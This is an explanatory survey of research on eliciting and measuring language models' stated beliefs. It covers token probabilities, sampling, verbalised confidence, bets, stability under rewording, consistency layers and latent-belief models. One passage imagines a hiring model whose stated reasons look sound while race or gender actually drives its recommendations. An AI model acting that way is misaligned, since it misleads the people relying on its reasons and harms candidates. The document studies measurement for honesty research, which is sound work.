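# Prompt-based belief elicitation and consistency layers in language models: stability under rewording and coverage of inconsistencies

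## What does it mean to ask a language model what it believes?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. Chat assistants generate replies by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. To find out what a model takes to be true, researchers mostly ask it in ordinary sentences and record the reply. Any such procedure is belief elicitation, and the truth value or probability the model gives a statement is its stated belief.

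A model's stated beliefs sometimes contradict each other. Suppose a model answers yes to "Is a swallow a bird?" and "Is it true that no bird has gills?", and then, in a fresh conversation, answers yes to "Does a swallow have gills?" The three answers cannot all be right, because the first two imply that a swallow has no gills. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example. The model had answered that a swallow is not a fish, but it still answered yes when asked whether a swallow has gills. It answered no when the earlier answer was placed before the question.

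A rewording changes the phrasing of a question but not its meaning or correct answer, as when "Does a swallow have gills?" becomes "Do swallows have gills?" Ideally, the model's answer doesn't change either. Some researchers deal with contradictions between a model's answers by adding a consistency layer, a separate program that collects the answers, checks them against rules such as "if X is a bird, X has no gills", and changes some of them without changing the model. If a model answered that a swallow is a bird and that it has gills, the layer would probably change the answer about gills.

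### Two definitions of belief

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, define belief narrowly. A model believes p if it answers yes to the question "Is p true?" They call this a simple, syntactic reading and mention a wider one, on which the model must also answer yes to paraphrases of p and to what p implies. The *BeliefBank* paper opens with the wider definition, on which a system appears to believe that eagles are birds if it gives the same answer to "Are eagles birds?" and "Is an eagle a type of bird?" and, as far as its other knowledge and reasoning abilities allow, also answers correctly that eagles lay eggs and have feathers.

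The wider definition needs that proviso because any belief has endless consequences, and no person accepts them all. A missed implication can also come from a factual mistake rather than an inconsistency. A model that says a swallow is a bird and has gills may just be wrong about birds, and it contradicts itself only if it also holds that birds have no gills.

The definition of belief determines what a rewording tests. Suppose a model answers yes to "Is a swallow a bird?" and no to "Do swallows belong to the birds?" On the narrow definition, this is a measurement problem, since two readings of what should be one quantity disagree. The researcher has to pick a standard wording or average over several. On the wide definition, the two answers are evidence that the model has no belief about whether swallows are birds, or at best a weak one.

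Researchers tend to define a model's belief broadly, so that it covers rewordings and implications, but measure it by the answer to a single question because that is easier. Even *BeliefBank* stores one yes or no and one strength score for each sentence. If belief is only that single answer, a consistency layer corrects it as soon as it changes what is stored, but under the broader definition the layer must also correct the answers to rewordings and implications.

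### What each way of asking measures

A plain yes or no gives a truth value but not the model's confidence in it. If the software always picks the most probable token, a model that puts 51% of its probability on "yes" returns the same word as one that puts 99% there. Most other formats are meant to recover this confidence.

The most direct of them reads the token probabilities themselves. In *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026), a study in which models play the part of customers, the prompt tells the model to answer exactly YES or NO, and the score is

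P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

at the first token the model generates. The division discards whatever probability went to other openings. The score therefore captures a leaning before any reasoning. In a second arm the model first writes two to four sentences of reasoning and then meets the same cue, so that the score becomes the probability of YES given the model's own rationale. The method also needs access that companies do not always grant: one commercial model in the study exposed no token probabilities.

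Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, raise the deeper objection that a token probability concerns which piece of text comes next, whereas a belief concerns a proposition, and it is unclear how to get from one to the other. A token probability also depends on the text that precedes it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and varied only the text before it, using five open models of seven to nine billion parameters and four question-answering datasets. The average probability of the answer's tokens was .149 after the bare question and .732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of answers also changed. The chance that a right answer outscored a wrong one rose from .568 to .757, so rescaling the probabilities would not undo the effect. Most of the shift came from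 the change of instruction, and it reappeared in four larger models of up to 72 billion parameters. Kim and Kang scored free answers, which a model can phrase in many ways. A prompt that allows only YES or NO probably reduces the dependence on wording but does not remove it.

A model's confidence in an answer can also be estimated by asking the same question many times and counting how often it gives that answer. In Keeling and Street's example, a model that names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials has a confidence of about 95%; if it names him 40 times and splits the rest between two other directors, its confidence in Fincher is 40%. For one-token answers drawn at random from the model's own probabilities, this share converges on the token probability, so the two methods agree. But the user can change the share by changing the sampling settings. Temperature,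 T, in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. With probabilities of 0.80 for yes and 0.20 for no, the share of yes answers is 0.94 at T = 0.5 and 0.67 at T = 2. Restricting the draw to the most probable tokens can push the share to 1. To avoid these effects, Keeling and Street suggest keeping the temperature used in training (typically 1) and sampling from the full distribution. They add that nobody has yet shown why the resulting shares should track a belief.

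One can also ask the model to state its probability as a number. This verbalised probability works with any model that writes text, but the model samples the number just as it samples the rest of its reply, so a single report is one of several it might have given. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Xiong and colleagues that stated confidence falls mostly between 80 and 100% and mostly on multiples of five. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers to be rated, the stated confidence changed with how a correct answer was written and barely distinguished it from a plausible wrong one.

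Multiple choice measures a model's preference among the options offered. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), a reliability audit, reads this preference from the probability of the answer letter at the first generated token, and notes that this is not the probability of the answer line a model writes after reasoning step by step. The format can also hide contradictions. In an example from Kassner and colleagues, a model that judges two statements separately accepts both that giraffes give live birth and that spiders do, with more confidence about spiders. If the two statements had been options A and B, the model would have had to choose one, and its answer would not have shown that it accepted both.

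Finally, a researcher can infer a belief from a choice. Suppose a bet wins r points if a statement is true and loses one point if it is false. A player who gives the statement probability p and maximises expected points accepts when p × r exceeds 1 − p, that is, when p is above 1/(r + 1). *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) used this rule with r set to 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. Each choice shows only whether the belief is above or below a threshold, and it depends on the model's preferences as well as its belief. A model that gives an event a 60% probability but refuses a 2:1 bet on it may be incoherent or may be imitating a cautious person.

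Economists encourage people to report their beliefs honestly by using payments that reward honesty. For a forecast of x, the Brier score pays 1 − (1 − x)² if the event happens and 1 − x² if it does not, so the expected payment is highest when x equals the forecaster's real probability. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) see little use for such payments with language models, because a model cannot receive the money and it is unclear whether it would care.

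The table applies all six formats to one statement, "The Danube flows through ten countries", for an imaginary model. The numbers are invented.

| Format | Response | Belief, taken at face value |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no question | "Yes" | true |
| Probability of the "yes" token | 0.56 on YES, 0.14 on NO, the rest elsewhere | 0.80 |
| Repeated samples, with reasoning first | yes in 66 of 100 | 0.66 |
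| Verbalised probability | "90%" | 0.90 |
| Multiple choice (eight, nine, ten or eleven) | 0.45 on ten, the highest of the four | 0.45 |
| Bet at 2:1 | declines | below 0.33 |

Reasoning may have lowered the 0.80 to 0.66, and caution may explain the refused bet. The inconsistency in the multiple-choice row is harder to justify, since a model that assigns a probability of 0.45 to there being ten countries should not answer yes when asked whether there are ten.

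### What would count as a belief

No row of that table is obviously the belief itself. One way to choose is interpretationism, a position associated with the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, which holds that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) illustrates this with people and apples: the supposition explains a great deal about what people do and nothing about apples. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) compares interpretationism with dispositionalism, the view that believing something means being disposed to act as if it were true, and finds that both base belief on how a system is disposed to act. A single answer samples only one of very many such dispositions.

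For an interpretationist, the belief about the Danube is whatever degree of confidence best predicts the responses in all six rows together, along with responses to further rewordings. A few stray answers do not rule out that belief. Smolin and Wilder point out that people also contradict themselves when a question is framed differently. They ask how well a supposed belief predicts a model's next response, but concede that a sceptic could accept every such prediction and still deny that the model believes anything.

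Keeling and Street think that researchers usually mean something stronger, a real state inside the model that helps cause its behaviour. They point out that the stated aim of much of this work is to make models honest about their own confidence. Well-calibrated numbers would not be enough for that, because a model could produce them by imitating a well-calibrated person. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have such states but find the evidence inconclusive. They add that even if the states exist, the usual measurement methods may not track them.

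Herrmann and Levinstein look for the state directly, in the model's internal activations. They doubt that behaviour alone will yield stable beliefs, and point out that researchers can inspect and alter a model's activations in a way they cannot with a brain. The usual tool is a probe, a small separate model that predicts from those activations whether the sentence being processed is true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, each a matter of degree, for saying that a probe has found something belief-like.

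Accuracy requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer, since true beliefs are supposed to explain its success. This requirement is too weak on its own. Probes trained by Azaria and Mitchell in 2023 did well until Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes' accuracy on a set of common facts then fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, apparently because they had picked up something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences.

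Coherence, in their broad sense, covers logical consistency, the axioms of probability and stability under rewording. For example, "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same degree of belief. A feature that doesn't track truth could meet this condition too, since one that marks what most Westerners believe could be about as coherent as one that marks what is true. Uniformity requires the same method of decoding to work across subjects, from cities to numbers. The two philosophers admit that this condition is for the investigator's convenience, and they report some weak evidence against it. Use requires the model to draw on the representation when it produces its output. Researchers can test this by switching the representation from true to false and checking whether the answers get worse in the expected way.

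These standards are for internal representations, which most of the methods above don't examine. Stability under rewording still matters for those methods, because a stated belief that depends on the phrasing gives an observer little information about the fact in question. The standard of use also has a behavioural counterpart. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability is the belief behind the decision, it should contain everything the model knows about the diagnosis, and decisions should shift systematically as it rises. They found that the decisions contained some information about the true diagnosis that the stated probabilities did not, though not much in the strongest models.

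### Why it matters in practice

People who rely on a model's decisions want reasons for them. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job candidates and justifies its recommendations. Its stated reasons might be unimpeachable even though the candidate's race or gender determined the recommendation, and nobody could tell without an independent measure of what the model believed about the candidate. In a medical example from Yamin and colleagues, a model that fails to ask a patient a follow-up question may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may be treating the question as a burden on the patient. The two faults need different fixes, and a trustworthy measure of the model's belief would distinguish them.

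Tests of lying depend even more heavily on such readings. To lie is to assert what one believes to be false, so an evaluator has to know what a model believes before calling its false statement a lie. The MASK honesty benchmark assumes that evaluators can know this. If a model affirms a fact when asked neutrally but denies it when its instructions give it a motive to, it appears to be lying. But if the model also changes its answer between two neutral wordings, the denial may be due more to the phrasing than to the motive.

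## How much do stated beliefs change when the question is reworded?

Researchers test how much a model's stated beliefs depend on phrasing by asking it the same question in several wordings and comparing the answers. They use different methods of comparison, which can give very different impressions of the same model. The table shows an invented example in which the right answer is always yes, because the Danube is the longer river.

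| | Wording | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the Danube longer than the Rhine? | yes |
| 2 | Does the Danube have a greater length than the Rhine? | yes |
| 3 | Is the Rhine shorter than the Danube? | no |
| 4 | Of the Danube and the Rhine, is the Danube the longer river? | yes |
| 5 | Is it true that the Danube is longer than the Rhine? | no |

### Measuring the change

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer. Five wordings make ten pairs. If three wordings get a yes and two get a no, the yes answers form three agreeing pairs and the no answers form one. Agreement is then 4/10, or 40%, which is the lowest possible score for five yes/no answers.

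The flip rate is the share of wordings that change the answer given to one standard wording. If wording 1 is the standard, two of the other four wordings change the answer, so the flip rate is 50%. If wording 3 is the standard, the rate is 75%. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher says which wording was the standard.

Entropy measures how evenly the answers divide. If a share pₖ of the wordings gets answer k, the entropy is

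H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

The entropy of a model's answers across rewordings is 0 when every wording gets the same answer. If 60% of the wordings get one answer and 40% get another, the entropy is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two possible answers. The maximum is higher for open questions, where five different answers to five wordings give 2.32 bits.

Spread in accuracy, which takes many questions to measure, is the difference between the model's highest and lowest accuracy across wordings. It is a common way to report sensitivity, but it can miss flipped answers altogether. In the next table, an imaginary model answers five yes/no questions, each in five wordings.

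| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Question B | wrong | right | right | wrong | right |
| Question C | right | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| Question D | wrong | right | wrong | right | right |
| Question E | right | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

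The spread is zero, yet pairwise agreement on every question is 40%, the lowest possible value. A difference in accuracy gives only a minimum for the share of answers that changed. If a model scores 10 points higher with one wording than with another, at least 10% of its answers changed, and the true share may be much larger because changes from right to wrong offset changes from wrong to right.

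Accuracy also cannot register a switch from one wrong answer to another. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, make this point and add that a model may give the same answer to two wordings with very different confidence. Their index takes the response yⱼ that the model gave to wording xⱼ and computes how probable the same response is after another wording xᵢ:

ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) × |log( P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ) )|

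N is the number of wordings and Lⱼ is the number of tokens in the response. A value of 0 means changing the wording does not affect the probabilities. At 0.7, the probability of a typical token roughly doubles or halves.

### Rewording and chance

Chat models sample their tokens at random, so an answer can change even when the question stays the same. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues asked open models each multiple-choice question ten times with identical wording and found that the small models had limited consistency (*Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*).

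The effect of rewording can be separated from random variation between answers to the same wording. Suppose a model answers yes with probability p to one wording and q to another. Two answers to the first wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two answers to the second with probability 2q(1 − q). One answer to each disagrees with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which exceeds the average of the first two probabilities by (p − q)². With p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, answers disagree 40% of the time on average when the wording is repeated and 44% of the time across the two wordings, so rewording adds only 4 percentage points. Researchers have to ask each wording more than once to measure this difference.

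*Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice? (2023)* is one of the few studies to compare rewording with plain repetition. It tested ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, on 122 common misconceptions. With four paraphrases added to the original question, Bard took more than one stance on 44.3% of the misconceptions and ChatGPT on 45.1%. With plain repetition, the rates were 14.8% for Bard and 29.5% for ChatGPT. Repetition alone thus accounts for about a third of Bard's inconsistency and about two thirds of ChatGPT's.

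Many researchers remove nearly all the sampling noise by setting the temperature to 0, or equivalently by greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable token. But this exaggerates small shifts, because a fall in the probability of yes from 51% to 49% flips the answer just as a fall from 99% to 1% does.

### The early results

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) made the standard early measurement, using models that fill in blanks. Their paper, *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, introduced ParaRel, a set of 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as "X premiered on Y" and "X originally aired on Y". They filled in X, left Y blank and checked whether a model chose the same word for each wording. They measured consistency on the 31 relations that allow only one right answer, and limited the models to a list of suitable candidates,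 which made the task easier.

BERT-large, the most consistent of the models, gave the same answer for 61.1% of pairs of reworded patterns. It was right 48.1% of the time with a standard pattern, but it gave the right answer in every pattern for only 29.5% of the facts. Agreement was higher for facts where at least one pattern elicited the right answer (65.2%) than for facts where none did (48.1%), so some of the instability probably reflects missing knowledge rather than an unstable belief. High agreement does not prove knowledge either, since a baseline that always gave the most common answer for a relation was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. Elazar and colleagues also trained BERT with a penalty for inconsistent predictions, which improved its consistency on relations outside the training set.

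*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) kept the words of each prompt and changed the formatting: capital letters, spacing, separators and the numbering of options. It tested ten random formats on each of 53 tasks, with a few solved examples at the top of each prompt. The median spread in accuracy across formats was 7.5 points. The largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, so at least 76% of its answers on that task switched between right and wrong. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions did not remove the effect. Formatting could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, switching formats gave the other a lead of at least two points about 14% of the time.

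### Yes/no questions, numbers and comparisons

Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, tested several open and commercial models on yes/no questions. They replaced words with synonyms or antonyms, added expressions that seek agreement, comparable to "isn't it?" in English, and then made those expressions stronger. Many models became more likely to answer yes when the question sought agreement. The models were particularly vulnerable to antonyms.

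Replacing a word with its antonym normally reverses the correct answer. A model that answers yes to "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?" should answer no when "longer" is replaced with "shorter". Swapping the rivers as well, as in wording 3 above, keeps the answer the same. Both versions test the same belief, but changing only the antonym also exposes a habit of answering yes, because a model with that habit accepts both the question and its opposite. Synonyms would not reveal this habit, since a model that always answers yes gives consistent answers to them. Takayama and colleagues found signs that some of these tendencies are already present after pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of text, and that later training does not fully remove them.

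Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten open models, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, for quantities such as river lengths, building heights and city populations, wording each question three ways. They measured the spread of the three answers by dividing their standard deviation by their mean, so answers of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 score 0.41. Larger models tended to give more consistent answers. However, they counted a missing number as zero, so a model that gives the same figure twice and declines once scores 0.71, worse than the 0.41 for three different figures. Some of the measured spread therefore comes from missing answers. One 8-billion-parameter model gave no usable number in 11.4% of cases on average.

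Lehmann and colleagues also asked the models to compare two items, wording each question three ways, such as "Which river is longer?" and "Which river extends further?" Most pairs got the same answer in all three wordings, and nearly all the rest split two to one. Larger models were more consistent. Asking for the smaller item instead of the larger tended to lower accuracy, but the difference was negligible for Qwen3-32B.

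The order of the two names had more influence. "The Danube or the Nile" and "the Nile or the Danube" offer the same choice, yet Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it tended to choose. For most small and medium models, order had a stronger effect than whether the model's own numbers pointed to the right answer. Comparing the numbers the models gave elsewhere would have produced the right answer more often than asking them directly did. Letting Qwen3 models reason before answering raised both their accuracy and their agreement with their own numbers by 5 to 9 points. In many of the reasoning texts that Lehmann and colleagues read, the model seemed to have settled on an answer before producing any figures to support it.

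Larger models were not more stable in a broader test. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, reworded three benchmarks and gave both the original and reworded versions to 23 models at temperature 0. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, substituting synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 points on average, and changing sentence structure lowered it by 1.64 points. GPT-5-mini lost 9.3 and 1.8 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 8.8 and 2.1. The smallest models lost the least, but this doesn't show that they are robust, because a model that is already close to guessing has little accuracy to lose.

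The larger figure probably overstates the effect of rewording. A language model chose the synonyms and was told to preserve technical terms, but in the example that Kostić and colleagues print, it changed "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Abraham Maslow's theory, to "Ladder of necessities". Someone who knew the theory well might hesitate at the new name. The structural changes kept the original words, so they are a cleaner test, though they worked only on sentences of a suitable form. Both figures are also net losses, so the number of individual answers that changed may be higher.

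Opinion questions have no correct answer, so researchers can only measure whether a model's answers agree across different wordings. Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, found that DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable of five models, while phrasing more easily swayed GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. They attribute the difference more to alignment and reasoning design than to size, but this is a guess, because they tested only five models, which differ in many other ways.

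### How much of the effect comes from scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, using greedy decoding. The templates varied the instructions, option labels and requested answer format.

For multiple-choice questions, the traditional method takes the most probable option as the model's choice and ignores what the model writes. If a template leads the model to start its reply with something other than an option, that choice may not match the answer it would have written. For free-text questions, researchers often extract the answer with fixed rules or count the words it shares with the correct answer, so a correct answer in unexpected words scores badly. Hua and colleagues replaced both methods with a second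 language model, which judged whether the full reply was right, given the question and the correct answer.

The judge greatly reduced the variation between templates on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under the old scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a model with nine billion parameters, ranged from 25%, which random guessing among four options would score, to 90%. The standard deviation fell from 0.28 to 0.005 with the judge. (Hua and colleagues also report a range of 0.17 with the judge, probably a slip for 0.017, because 12 figures with a range of 0.17 have a standard deviation of at least 0.035.) The average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when they put the models in the same order, rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models. On MATH, where the older method already recognised equivalent formulas, the correlation was about 0.96 with either method.

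This is good evidence that scoring produced many of the large swings, including those after a switch from lettered to numbered options. It may also explain part of what Sclar and colleagues found, because their main results came from ranking the probabilities of the allowed answers. Nobody in either study rescored the old LLaMA-2 replies with a judge, so the size of that part is unknown. Chatterjee and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. In all eight of their models, changing the template altered answer probabilities on MMLU far more than paraphrasing did. For the chat version of Llama 3 8B, the index was 1.05 for templates and 0.13 for paraphrases, which means probabilities changed by factors of about 2.9 and 1.1 per token.

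Rigid scoring and careless paraphrasing can also occur together. In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) used language models to write nine variations of each of 11,469 questions. One original question asks in which city the Blue and White Niles meet, and the answer is Khartoum. A variation replaces "city" with "geographical location", and the vague reply "Sudan's confluence" counts as an error even though the question is now vague too.

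Even Hua and colleagues' data show some sensitivity to rewording. Human annotators marked the replies to 50 questions per benchmark, 300 in all, under all 12 templates. Correctness varied with the template on 27% of the questions, and on 48% of those from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Hua and colleagues regard this as minimal variation, and for comparing models it may be. Their agreement statistic, Fleiss' kappa (κ), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was 0.81. If a is the overall share of right answers, two templates differ in correctness on an average share (1 − κ) × 2a(1 − a) of the questions. Since 2a(1 − a) is never more than one half, that share is at most about 9.5%. Changing the template once therefore rarely changes whether an answer is correct, but a researcher who tries a dozen templates will find that a fair number of stated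 beliefs change.

Better scoring does not fix yes/no answers that change with the wording. If a model answers yes to one wording and a plain no to another with the same meaning, a judge has no unusual phrasing to allow for. The same is true when a model picks the Danube if the rivers are named in one order and the Nile if the order is reversed. For eight of Lehmann and colleagues' ten models, the program failed to read the answer in fewer than 1% of such comparisons. Hua and colleagues also did not change the content of the questions, so their experiment does not show how synonyms, antonyms or leading phrases affect answers. Shifts in token probabilities remain a problem for anyone who infers confidence from those probabilities, even when the written answer stays the same.

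### When the question is about the user's belief

Phrasing can also make models appear to have a general weakness. Suzgun and colleagues reported in 2025 that models often fail to acknowledge a user's false belief. A model told "I believe that X" and then asked "Do I believe that X?" should answer "yes" whether or not X is true, but models answered "no" more often when X was false. The test measures what a model says about the user's belief, not what the model itself believes about X.

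Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated the test on ten open models, using 18 expressions instead of only "believe". (An earlier version, *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?*, covered nine models.) They used 1,000 statements, half of them false. With "believe", accuracy was 28 points lower on false statements than on true ones. With "I vaguely remember", it was 50 points lower, and with "I seriously doubt", it was 14 points higher. The position of the "yes" option did not explain the errors. The expressions range in meaning from doubt to certainty, so they are not rewordings of one another, but the correct answer is yes in every case.

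Nguyen and Salim think the models confuse two tasks and answer whether X is true instead of the question they were asked. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 42.9% of the texts mainly checked the facts. On false statements, these texts led to the right answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. This explanation also fits the reversal, because a model that checks the facts would tend to confirm a doubt about a false statement. To test whether fact-checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction not to fact-check. Accuracy on false statements rose from 48.3% to 80.7% for a group of four expressions including "believe" and "think", while an instruction to fact-check lowered it to 37.2%. The models could mostly do the task once the prompt made clear which question to answer.

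If that account is right, a mistaken "no" in this test suggests that the model itself believes X is false. Researchers who ask about the model's beliefs face the opposite risk, because a question meant to find out what the model believes may instead prompt it to go along with the user.

The size of rewording effects in the leading systems of 2026 remains uncertain. Nguyen and Salim's test includes four open Qwen 3.5 models from 2026, the largest with 35 billion parameters, but no closed frontier model, and it covers only a single turn of conversation. Lehmann and colleagues' results suggest that the effects shrink as models grow, but Kostić and colleagues found no steady relation with size. In their test, GPT-5-mini lost about as much accuracy as Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, when words were replaced with synonyms.

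## Can many questions measure a belief that one question misses?

For an interpretationist, a model's belief is the degree of confidence that best predicts its answers to many prompts. A researcher can look for it by treating each answer as an imperfect measurement, estimating the belief from some of the answers, and using that estimate to predict the others. If the answers are largely unrelated, no single degree of confidence will predict them.

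Smolin and Wilder ran this test on nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, with 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, each case is a patient profile from an American health survey, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second domain, each case is a partial transcript of Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, and the unknown is whether a certain player is a werewolf. In the third, the model reads about a social science experiment and judges whether the average result was higher in condition A than in condition B. The table shows the medical version of the 16 questions asked about each case.

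| Type of question | Number | Medical version |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical probability | 1 | How probable is it that the patient has the disease? |
| Likelihood scale | 1 | Choose from five levels, "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| Probability range | 1 | Choose one of five ranges |
| Plain decision | 1 | Recommend screening or not |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3% |
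| Decision with costs | 4 | Missing the disease costs 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as much as a needless screening |
| Bet | 4 | Win 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |

### From answers to a belief

The latent belief, z, is a number from 0 to 1 for each case. For each yes/no decision j, Smolin and Wilder assume that

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z)

Here aⱼ = 1 means that the model's decision is yes, for example to recommend screening, and Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) is the probability of a yes when the model's belief is z. The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Logits can take any value, so a straight line on the logit scale never gives a probability outside the range 0 to 1. The slope βⱼ measures how strongly the decision depends on the belief, and it must be positive so that a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. The intercept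 αⱼ sets how likely a yes is overall. The tipping point, the belief at which yes and no are equally likely, is where logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ.

With invented values of α = 2.2 and β = 2, the tipping point is a belief of 0.25. The model recommends screening with probability 10% when z is 0.1 and 80% when z is 0.4. With α = 6.6 and β = 6, the tipping point is the same, but the probabilities become 0.1% and 98%, so the model behaves almost as if it applied a fixed rule.

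Smolin and Wilder use a different formula for the verbalised probability, treating it as a random draw from a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1, with mean z and precision φ. The standard deviation of the draw is √(z(1 − z)/(φ + 1)), so when φ = 15, stated probabilities typically differ from a belief of 0.2 by about 0.1. This formula also sets the scale of z, which would otherwise rank the cases but could not be read as a probability. The two five-option questions use an extended version of the yes/no formula.

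Without these restrictions on how z relates to the answers, one sufficiently long decimal could encode all 16 replies, and every possible pattern of behaviour would count as a belief. The model also assumes that the answers are independent once z is known, so z has to account for everything they have in common.

A program estimates the slopes, the intercepts, φ and the overall distribution of z from some of the cases. For each new case, it is given only some of the answers, uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each value of z is, and predicts the other answers. Suppose z is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. If z is 0.1, the model recommends screening with probability 10%, as above, and accepts a certain bet with probability 20%. If z is 0.4, those probabilities are 80% and 90%. When the model recommends screening, the odds become 8 to 1 that z is 0.4, and the predicted chance that it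 accepts the bet rises from 55% to 82%.

### How well one number predicts the answers

Smolin and Wilder used the answers to the three probability questions to predict the 13 decisions, and the decisions to predict those answers. They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, leaving out pairs with the same answer. Guessing scores 0.5. For highly capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers. Predictions for less capable models scored much lower. Letting z consist of two numbers, or replacing the straight lines with flexible curves, did not detectably improve the predictions.

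In those tests the program had already seen the same 16 questions about other cases. A harder test asked it to predict decisions of a kind it had never seen, using one formula for all of them:

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τⱼ)]

The threshold τⱼ is the probability above which the instruction calls for a yes. For example, it is 33.3% for a bet at 2:1 or for a decision in which missing the disease is twice as bad as a needless screening. A model that followed its instructions perfectly would have α = 0 and a very large β. The program estimated α and β from two of the three framings (thresholds, costs and bets) and predicted the third. It did the same across the three domains, and across framings and domains at once. For the most capable models, concordance stayed close to 1 when the belief came from other decisions, and the predictions accounted for about 60 to 80% of the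 variation. Predictions for weaker models lost much more accuracy, so an observer would have to estimate their α and β separately for each setting.

The transfer between domains is the most impressive result, because nothing in a kidney patient's profile helps to predict a vote in Werewolf. A regular way of turning a degree of belief into a decision carried over instead.

Asking 16 questions may nevertheless be unnecessary. Smolin and Wilder compared predictions from the verbalised probability alone with predictions from all the answers except the one being predicted. They counted only concordance above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so if the two methods scored 0.86 and 0.90 respectively, the single question would recover 0.36/0.40, or 90%, of the above-chance concordance. For the best models it recovered over 90%. It recovered noticeably less for weak models, so extra questions help most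 with them. But weak models' latent beliefs also predicted their behaviour less well, which makes these models the hardest to describe as having beliefs.

The fitted tipping points also show how closely models follow instructions, since each should equal the threshold τ that the instruction implies. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed values. Weaker models had tipping points that depended on the framing, and they often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. Such a model might refuse a bet that its stated probability favours, yet still accept bets more readily when it considers the case more likely. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models can have degrees of belief without holding them directly as probabilities.

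Because of this flexibility, a model can do well on the main test even if changes in wording shift its answers. If one phrasing made a model answer yes more often for every case, the program would fit a higher intercept for that question, and the predictions would be just as good. High concordance in the main test therefore shows that a model's answers rank the cases similarly when the question changes, but the answers themselves may still differ.

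### Beliefs that form during reasoning

All 16 prompts told the model to reason before answering, and the reasoning differs from one attempt to the next. To measure how much this affects the answers, Smolin and Wilder sampled five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each piece, which gave 750 answers per model and domain. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the stated probability for the same case.

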